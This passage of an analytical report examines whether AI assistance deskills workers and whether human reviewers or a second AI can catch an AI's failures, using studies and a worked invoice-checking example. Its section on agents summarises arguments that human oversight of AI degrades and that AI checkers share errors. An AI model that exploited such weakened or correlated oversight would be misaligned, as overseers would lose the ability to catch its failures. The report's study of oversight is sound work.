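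The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, which the Japanese team argued was too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor saw them. The team argued instead that the two patient groups probably differed in some way the matching had missed. Such a difference seems more likely than experienced doctors overlooking cancers of this size, but the study can't rule out distraction.

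This dispute is about how people perform while using the AI, so it doesn't show whether anyone lost skill. But a rise in the total number of faults found can hide a fall in the number of serious ones found.

### A newer study in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, to test directly for skill loss. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least five millimetres.

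| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced endoscopists' performance stayed about the same throughout. The inexperienced ones, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found more growths with AI. Their overall detection rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but this was largely because the three who started with the lowest rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the AI had neither taught the endoscopists anything lasting nor deskilled them.

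The study is better designed for this purpose than the Polish one, but it had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The result for the experienced group is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so it does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The evidence that AI assistance deskills experienced endoscopists is weak. One study found a decline that changes in patients and workload might explain, and two others found none. The Polish figures do not prove that a firm's staff will lose a fifth of their ability in three months, nor does a study of six experienced doctors settle the question.

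### The benefit while the AI is on

A possible loss of skill has to be weighed against what AI adds when it works. The largest study of that benefit comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The agency randomly chose 42 facilities to receive AI, and 97 others continued without it.

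The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at the others. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026) reports that the benefit did not depend on how good the endoscopists were beforehand, and that even those who had found adenomas in more than 65% of patients improved. AI did not significantly increase the detection of cancers or serrated lesions, and the study could not show whether AI would prevent cancer later.

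These results also partly address the worry about unfair comparisons. Detection was better at the facilities with AI than at those without it, and figures from before the AI arrived show that it had also improved over time at the AI facilities. A decline among doctors in the comparison group could not have caused that improvement.

The study does not establish whether the endoscopists lost skill, because the records did not show which colonoscopies at facilities with AI were done without it. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, a quarter worried about relying on the AI too much. The agency has since bought the devices for all its facilities. That is a reasonable response to the results, but the agency can no longer use the 97 facilities that had worked without AI as a comparison group.

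Not everyone who has AI available relies on it. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert. Those in mid-career tended to search for themselves and use the AI as a safety net, while most of the oldest had stopped using it because false alarms distracted them. None depended on the AI alone to find growths. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common these habits are, but they suggest that studies of skill loss disagree partly because some endoscopists ignore the AI and so have no reason to lose skill from it.

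### Fractions and reading after a few minutes of AI

The colonoscopy studies followed people at work for months or years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Random assignment makes it easier to tell whether AI caused a difference, but such short experiments can't show what happens over a career.

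In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked on 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, could ask an AI for help with the first 12. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%), although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

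Much of this gap may have come from the way the researchers excluded people. They dropped participants who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, on the grounds that they could not do basic fractions. But someone with AI who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying its answers. After this check and an attention check, the researchers had excluded only 6 of the 191 people with AI, but 43 of the 163 without it. The exclusions removed many of the weakest members of the group without AI, which raised its average.

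Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first took a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of both groups. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The AI group again skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

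The 6-point gap is the better estimate of the effect on fractions. The gap also remained among people who had answered every question in the opening test correctly. They solved 78% of the problems with AI and 85% without.

A third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for an American university entrance test. After losing the AI, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while those who had never had it answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. This experiment was smaller, with 168 people left after exclusions, and its opening test had only one question.

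In the second experiment, 61% of those with access to the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by the group who never had AI. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more able or more motivated to begin with, not because asking for hints protects skill. Such a difference probably explains the results of the 12% who had access but said they didn't use it. They solved 89%, well above the group who never had AI, although neither group used it.

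### Learning something new with AI

Most adults have already learned fractions. Two other randomised experiments tested people on material they were still learning, so they provide better evidence about never-skilling.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes, another with a version of GPT-4 that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version designed to tutor them by giving hints.

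The students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48% higher than the textbook group while practising, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues think they used the chatbot as a "crutch". The students with the tutoring version also did better in practice, and they avoided most of the harm to their exam grades. This suggests that an AI's design affects how much people learn from it. The evidence is stronger than that from the hint-seekers in Liu's experiment, because the researchers assigned the two versions at random.

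A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the ordinary chatbot was a great success. Similarly, a manager who looked only at the work a new invoice clerk does with AI couldn't tell whether she could check an invoice without it, even after half a year of excellent results.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 software developers in a situation much like learning at work. All of them knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI that could write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

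The developers with AI scored 50% on the quiz and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the developers without AI running into more errors and learning from fixing them. That should concern any organisation that expects its staff to find an AI's errors.

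The developers with AI gained little time in return, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how developers had used the AI. Four who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. Two people are too few to show that this method works, and they chose it themselves rather than being assigned to it.

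More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. Developers at every level of experience scored lower with AI. The experiment therefore supports the concern that experienced workers can also fail to learn something new, such as how to recognise a new kind of invoice fraud, if AI handles it from the start. But the quiz came straight after the task, so the result doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from AI agents that do the work without the user having to ask questions.

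### Workers who kept or gained skill

Some people improve with AI and keep the improvement when it is unavailable. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, describes a study of customer-support workers by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When their AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from it. However, this result is about speed, which usually fades less than accuracy.

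Yao also summarises a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had been using it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their work was more often either poor or good. The researchers think AI helped some juniors learn faster and took the place of learning for others.

Chess players have had longer to adapt to computers than almost anyone. Yao cites research in which training with chess programs raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A player training against a program still has to choose every move, whereas a program that checks invoices usually takes over the work a clerk would have learned from.

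Yao's own study covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site cannot enforce limits on AI use. Some users also compete in international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, so Yao could compare their practice on the site with their performance in these contests.

The data did not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users with no link to the supervised contests, those with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT appeared, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Among users with such a link, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. For recent entrants who reached the main university contest, a larger increase in these signs before the contest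 was associated with higher team scores, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Yao interprets the results to mean that some people practise with AI while others have it do their practice for them, and that contests without AI select the first kind. Other explanations also fit the results. A programmer who solves more problems at the first attempt may have used AI or may have improved. The shift in practice also didn't closely coincide with the release of the main AI tools. The study is stronger evidence that practice records can't reveal a person's skill than that AI use raises or lowers it.

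### Forgetting, making less effort and never learning

People who do worse without AI may have lost a skill, never learned it, or made less effort. Newspaper reporters often call all three deskilling.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the Polish result. The endoscopists did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, not far below the 795 they had done before. Doctors with decades of experience probably wouldn't forget how to spot adenomas in three months while still working unaided on many days. If AI did cause part of the fall, reduced effort is a more plausible reason. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

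Liu's participants can't have forgotten fractions in ten minutes either. The extra skipping suggests that some had stopped trying, perhaps because problems feel more tedious after a machine has been solving them in seconds. Their pay did not depend on their answers, whereas a clerk who could lose her employer thousands of dollars has more reason to persist. The group without AI had also just worked through about a dozen problems and seen the solutions to those they got wrong, so part of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed.

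The students in Bastani's experiment and the developers in Shen and Tamkin's mostly failed to learn something new. None of these randomised experiments showed experienced people losing an established skill through disuse.

An invoice firm could tell the explanations apart by testing people without AI more than once. The patterns in this table follow from the definitions and the research on relearning, but nobody has yet confirmed them for invoice clerks.

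| Explanation | What the firm would probably see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | A clerk with good past scores does badly even when she tries hard, then improves over several weeks | Regular practice |
| Reduced effort | Her scores recover almost at once when she knows that nobody else will check the invoice | Clear responsibility and a reason to look carefully |
| Skill never learned | She has no good past score, and a few weeks of practice are not enough | Full training on real cases |

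### Taking people off the work altogether

In all of these studies, people remained involved in every step. The endoscopists still examined every patient, the support workers still answered customers, and even the developers who had AI write all their code had to submit it themselves. The former clerks in the invoice firm, by contrast, would not examine any invoices.

The studies that found no skill loss therefore give the firm little reason to expect its clerks to keep their skill. Okumura's endoscopists kept their skill while regularly working without AI, and Pedersen's kept theirs while examining every patient with their own eyes. A clerk who has moved to other duties gets neither kind of practice, so the older research on people who stopped practising is more relevant to her, even though most of it took place in laboratories. The case of the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to track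 depreciation is closer still to hers, but nobody measured how much the staff had known beforehand.

The worrying studies don't apply directly to a worker who takes over after an AI has failed, either. If the Polish endoscopists had become less attentive because they expected help, a clerk in that position might not have the same problem, since she would know no help was coming, but she could still have forgotten what a forged invoice looks like.

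For newcomers, the experiments are closer to full removal. Bastani's students and Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less when AI did part of the work for them. A recruit to the invoice firm would do none of the work, so she would probably learn no more than they did. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a related worry, raised in an editorial on the veterans study, that AI might hide a gap in trainee endoscopists' skills until someone takes the AI away.

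Syfrah, a website that reproduces clinical trial records, lists a planned randomised trial in which trainee endoscopists will learn with or without AI and then swap. It will measure the share of adenomas they miss, which is much closer to a catch rate than the measures in the Polish and Norwegian studies. But these trainees will also keep examining patients throughout. A direct test of what happens when people stop doing a step entirely would randomly assign some experienced people to stop and others to continue, then test both groups without AI a year later.

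## Whether a reviewer will catch the AI's failures

Suppose the invoice firm hands the step to the AI and keeps one former clerk to review the invoices the AI approves and stop any faulty ones. The clerks caught 85% of faulty invoices when they did the checking, so the director might expect her to catch about 85% of those the AI misses.

There are good reasons to expect less. The faults left for her are the ones the AI missed, and some of them are hard for anyone to see. In the shadow run, the clerks caught 12 of the 16 faulty invoices that the AI missed (75%), but with so few invoices the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Those clerks were in full practice and used to finding a fault in about one invoice in 50, but only about one in 600 of the 9,800 or so invoices that the AI approves each month is faulty.

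The reviewer also has time to open fewer than half of the invoices the AI approves, at two minutes each. Even if she opened half and spotted 80% of the faults in them, she would catch only 40% of the faults the AI missed.

Even when the reviewer opens a faulty invoice, she may miss the fault. She may have lost the skill to recognise it, her attention may have faded, faults may be so rare that she no longer expects one, or she may trust the AI's approval too much. Most of the recent evidence is about trust and comes from studies of doctors.

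### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with the sources it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (65%).

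The sources seem to have mattered a great deal. Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so those who already half believed the AI may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, an invoice AI that shows a purchase order beside each approval could persuade a reviewer in the same way when it has picked the wrong order.

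Those doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A reviewer usually starts from the AI's output, which may make errors harder to spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-written drafts caught only a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73%, while the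 doctors who received sound recommendations scored 85%.

That gap probably overstates how far the errors misled the doctors. One group had useful help on all six cases and the other on only three, so even a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would have had less help. The trial had no third group working without AI, which would have separated the effect of being misled from the effect of having less help.

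Some studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, are more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI suggestion in only 12 observations, or 0.2%.

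These percentages are shares of all the assessments, including those where the AI made no error to catch, so an invoice firm can't treat them as evidence of a high catch rate. A reviewer at the invoice firm who caught none of the AI's 16 misses would follow it into error on 0.16% of the approved invoices, which is lower than the pathologists' 0.2%.

### Why skill matters to a reviewer

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how skill and trust interact. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

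| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital with an AI that was nearly always right could not have told its best radiologists from its newest by their results. The groups differed greatly only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right.

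*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that those with more training were much less likely to follow a wrong AI estimate, but the sample is very small. Both studies also compare people with different amounts of experience, and a former clerk who is out of practice differs from a beginner. She may remember that invoices can contain kinds of errors that the AI misses, even if she has become slow at finding them.

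### Rare faults

Even a skilled reviewer can miss faults because she rarely sees one. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target were far more likely to miss it when it was rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), researchers have since found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers, and it has proved hard to reduce.

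*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, keeping cancer rare at about 1% of scans. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

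The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the sessions differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. Part of the effect may be that the radiologists were less willing to report a possible cancer when cancer was rare. They also raised fewer false alarms then, although chance could explain that difference.

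Faults at the invoice firm would be rarer still. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research by Mitroff and Biggs using a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The faults the AI misses would be in 0.16% of approved invoices, which is close to the rarer group. The players were not professionals, so the 27% doesn't predict how many faults a clerk would find. The players regularly found other banned items, which suggests that the rarity of each type of fault matters too. A reviewer who often finds wrong prices could still overlook a bill from a supplier that doesn't exist.

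One older experiment is more encouraging. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, but miss far fewer of them if they can go back and correct their last answer. An undo button could help an invoice reviewer who clicks "approve" too quickly and realises it a moment later, but it wouldn't help if she never noticed the wrong price.

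A better AI makes this problem worse for the reviewer because its faults are rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that checking very accurate output can therefore cost more than checking mediocre output. It also cites an analysis in which Bastani and Cachon conclude that an employer has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. The firm may still benefit from the better AI, since it pays fewer faulty invoices.

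### Fading attention

In the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this in an experiment where people watched a clock-like display for two hours and had to spot occasional signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later studies found that most of the loss happens within 20 to 35 minutes.

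In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth could restore performance with a break or an interruption, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. After 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about why performance declines. People may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or look away and think about something else.

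This research is weaker evidence about invoices than the research on rare targets. Mackworth's signals vanished almost at once, whereas an invoice stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. The rare-target effect appears even when people can look for as long as they like. Critics described in a report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also noted that the decline over time had been found almost entirely in simple laboratory tasks, and that one researcher had never seen it in realistic simulations of radar search. In some experiments with complex displays, people's detection rate stayed steady for hours, although they missed signals throughout. A reviewer may therefore miss faulty invoices more because they are rare than because her concentration fades.

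### A normal month and a failure episode

Suppose a well-practised reviewer catches 70% of the faulty invoices that the AI misses, close to what the clerks managed in the shadow run. Another reviewer, who has lost much of her skill, catches 30%. Both percentages are of all the faulty invoices the AI misses, including those the reviewer never opens. In a failure episode, the AI catches only half of the month's 200 faulty invoices.

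| Invented figures | Faulty invoices the AI misses | Paid if the reviewer catches 70% | Paid if the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 16 | About 5 | About 11 |
| Failure episode | 100 | 30 | 70 |

In a normal month, the firm does better with either reviewer than it did with the clerks, who let 30 faulty invoices through. If a poor reviewer replaces a good one, the firm makes about six more faulty payments a month, and it won't notice them because nobody knows about a fault that both the AI and the reviewer have missed. The director will see the reviewer's reported faults fall from about 11 a month to about five, and could easily conclude that the AI has improved.

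Then a large supplier changes its invoice layout and the AI starts to fail. The firm now pays 30 faulty invoices with the good reviewer, the same as when the clerks did the work, and 70 with the poor one. The difference has grown from six invoices to 40, although neither reviewer's ability has changed since the month before. The firm lost the skill long ago, but the loss was hard to see until the AI failed.

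This calculation assumes that each reviewer's catch rate stays the same during the failure, but it may not. Faults would now make up about one in 100 approved invoices, which should make them easier to notice. Even the poor reviewer would go from finding about five a month to about 30, so a firm that tracked her catches could stop payments within days. But she can only report faults she recognises. If the AI is failing because of a new kind of fraud she has never seen, the number she reports may hardly change.

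### Measuring the reviewer's catch rate

A reviewer's override rate is a poor measure of how well she catches the AI's faults, though many firms would judge her by it. In a normal month, the good reviewer would override about 11 of 9,800 approvals and the poor one about five, so both would agree with the AI about 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who queried 11 invoices at random would have the same override rate as the good one but would almost certainly find no faults.

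*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests also watching whether review times drop while approval rates stay constant. This pattern could be a useful warning, especially if review times fall to a few seconds. But people also get faster as they learn a job, and someone can look at an invoice for two minutes without comparing it with the contract.

Rechecking a random sample of the invoices the reviewer approved would be more direct, but too few of them are faulty for this to work. If an auditor rechecked 1,000 of these invoices each month, he would find about one faulty invoice a month with the poor reviewer and one every two months with the good one. He would have to recheck nearly all the approved invoices to tell the two reviewers apart.

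The firm can get a usable estimate of how often a reviewer catches the AI's failures by planting faults, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. It should take faulty invoices that the AI approved in the replay or the shadow run, change the names and dates, and put them among the approved invoices. If a manager invents obvious errors instead, the firm will learn only how well the reviewer catches obvious errors. Someone also has to make sure no planted invoice gets paid. In Evans's study, the radiologists learned that a scan was a test only when they tried to enter an abnormal report, and none said they had recognised a planted scan.

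Suppose the firm plants 50 of these invoices and the reviewer catches 35. Her true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%, so the firm can tell a rate of 70% from 30% but not from 60%. If the firm planted all 50 in one month, she would have 66 faults to find instead of 16, and she would probably do better than usual because faults were more common. Planting five a month would avoid most of this problem but take ten months. The firm also needs to count her false alarms, as it did for the clerks.

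To find out why she scored low, the firm can give her a separate test with similar faults and tell her that half the invoices are faulty. If she finds most of the faults, she still has the skill, and it is more likely that she scored low because faults were rare, she wasn't paying enough attention or she trusted the AI too much. Hiding the AI's decisions on some of her normal work would show how much her trust in the AI contributes. If she misses the faults even when she knows they are there, she has probably lost the skill or never had it.

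### Checking with software or a second AI

A director who knew all this might reasonably prefer not to rely on a human reviewer, because software can check every invoice and isn't affected by boredom. Even an ordinary program without AI can refuse to pay the same invoice number twice or flag a price that differs from the order. Such rules are cheap and don't depend on the AI being right, but they catch only faults that someone anticipated. A second AI could look for the others.

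A second AI helps only so far as it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the standard formula for how often two systems make the same error. Applied to invoices, it gives:

share of faults both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that each AI misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. Suppose both AIs miss 8%, or 16 of the 200 faulty invoices. If their misses are unrelated, r is 0 and only about one faulty invoice gets past both. If they miss the same invoices, r is 1 and all 16 get past both, as many as with one AI.

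Real systems fall somewhere in between. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 AI models judge whether statements were true. In one set of measurements, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At those correlations, about seven faulty invoices would get past both of the firm's AIs if they were from the same family, and about five if they were from different families. A second AI could do about as well in a normal month as the good reviewer, and choosing one from a different developer would catch only one or two more faulty invoices. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured these correlations on invoices.

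The number of faults that could get past both AIs varies much more in a failure episode. If only the first AI misreads the supplier's new layout, the second misses 16 of the 200 faults, so at most 16 can get past both. Either human reviewer would let far more through. If both AIs misread the layout in the same way, the firm could pay all 100. Two AIs from different companies can fail together if they both read text from the same faulty scanning software, so the firm has to ask which events could make both fail.

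There is plenty of evidence that AIs share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. A newer, better pair of AIs may therefore be no more independent than an older pair. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the average correlation of 0.39:

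9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right, compared with 91% for the best model alone. Yet on 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

That 98% matters to the invoice firm because it can hold any invoice that either AI queries and have someone look at it, instead of taking a vote. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling the systems' findings uses the differences between them, which a majority vote mostly discards.

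The drawback is more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Too many of them can make people stop paying attention. In the study by Barkun and colleagues, the oldest endoscopists had mostly given up on their AI for this reason. The paper cites colonoscopy studies with 26 or 27 false alerts per examination.

All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness when AI checkers compared doctors' notes with transcripts of the consultations. When a flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the checkers scored it below a sound one 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Checking improved when an AI first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two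 such methods still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions.

Human reviewers may have an advantage here. In the study by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught few of either. At the invoice firm, a reviewer might notice that a credit note the supplier promised by phone has never arrived, while two AIs both approve the invoice because everything in the file matches. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that AI can't detect some types of error. In the simulation, more jurisdictions reached their error target when people also reviewed cases that the AI had not flagged. This result largely follows from the assumption, but a firm can test the assumption on its own invoices by looking for errors that its clerks caught and both AIs missed.

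AI checkers also vary widely in quality. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and found detection rates from under 5% to about 84%. A checker needs access to the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI that reviewed drafts about companies' accounts and could look up lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A second AI that sees only the first one's summary of an invoice can check little more than whether the summary makes sense.

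The firm can also use AI to direct a reviewer's attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors, half the cases came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the judgements of three AIs from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't show which addition helped, but it suggests that AIs with partly shared errors can still give a reviewer useful warnings.

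### Do AI agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues make a more general case against relying on reviewers. They discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. The person receives so many requests that she starts approving them without looking. The agent's records of its work are long and arrive faster than she can read them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer", because she is meanwhile losing the skills she would need to judge those records.

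Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must answer for. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reading them takes attention that reviewers are already short of, and a wrong explanation can be persuasive. In Chanda's study, for example, some doctors gave up right answers because of a convincing source. A third objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet and that current rules still require oversight.

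This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Some of it is programmers' own accounts of how tedious it is to supervise coding agents. The paper gives good reasons to expect review to get worse over time, but it doesn't measure how much worse.

Review worked in several studies. With the AI, 37 of the 46 doctors in Chanda's study became more accurate and only one became less accurate. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The lung pathologists also improved far more often than they got worse. But these doctors, like the endoscopists, were still examining each case themselves. A former clerk who clicks through hundreds of approvals a day is more like the overworked supervisors whom Mitchell and colleagues describe.

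Her job is easier than theirs in one respect. An invoice needs one decision, and most of the evidence is in one file, so she doesn't have to follow a long chain of actions as it happens. That would change if the firm also let the AI negotiate with suppliers and update the price list, because the invoice would then match a wrong price the AI itself had entered.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may treat a tired reviewer's approvals as evidence of success and train the next version of the AI on them. The invoice firm could unintentionally contribute to this by sending the vendor its reviewed invoices as examples of correct decisions. The AI would then learn to approve invoices with the same kinds of faults that the reviewer missed.

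## Deciding whether to hand over the step, and what lost skill costs

The invoice firm can keep its clerks, let the AI work alone, add a reviewer, or add a reviewer who also checks some invoices by hand every month to stay in practice. For each option, it can estimate the cost of a typical year:

yearly cost = labour + AI fees + (missed faults × cost of each) + (chance of having to take the step back × cost of rebuilding skill)

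The number of missed faults depends on how often the AI has a failure episode and how long each lasts before somebody notices. If the director uses only the error rate from the shadow run, they will underestimate how many faults the AI will miss.

### Pricing the four options

Suppose each missed fault costs the firm $2,000 and an hour of staff time costs $40. The AI has one month-long failure a year. The clerks would still catch 85% of faults during that month, because they can read the supplier's new layout and the AI can't. The reviewer catches 70% of the AI's misses if she stays in practice and 30% if she doesn't.

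The clerks' checking takes two minutes an invoice and costs about $160,000 a year. A full-time reviewer costs $72,000. To stay in practice, the reviewer and a colleague check 1,000 invoices a month by hand, which takes 100 hours a month and costs $48,000 a year. This assumes six minutes an invoice, three times what a clerk takes, to allow for slower work and for going over the results.

| Invented figures for one year | Labour | Faulty invoices paid | Cost of those invoices | Total before AI fees |
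|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | $160,000 | 360 | $720,000 | $880,000 |
| AI alone | $0 | 276 | $552,000 | $552,000 |
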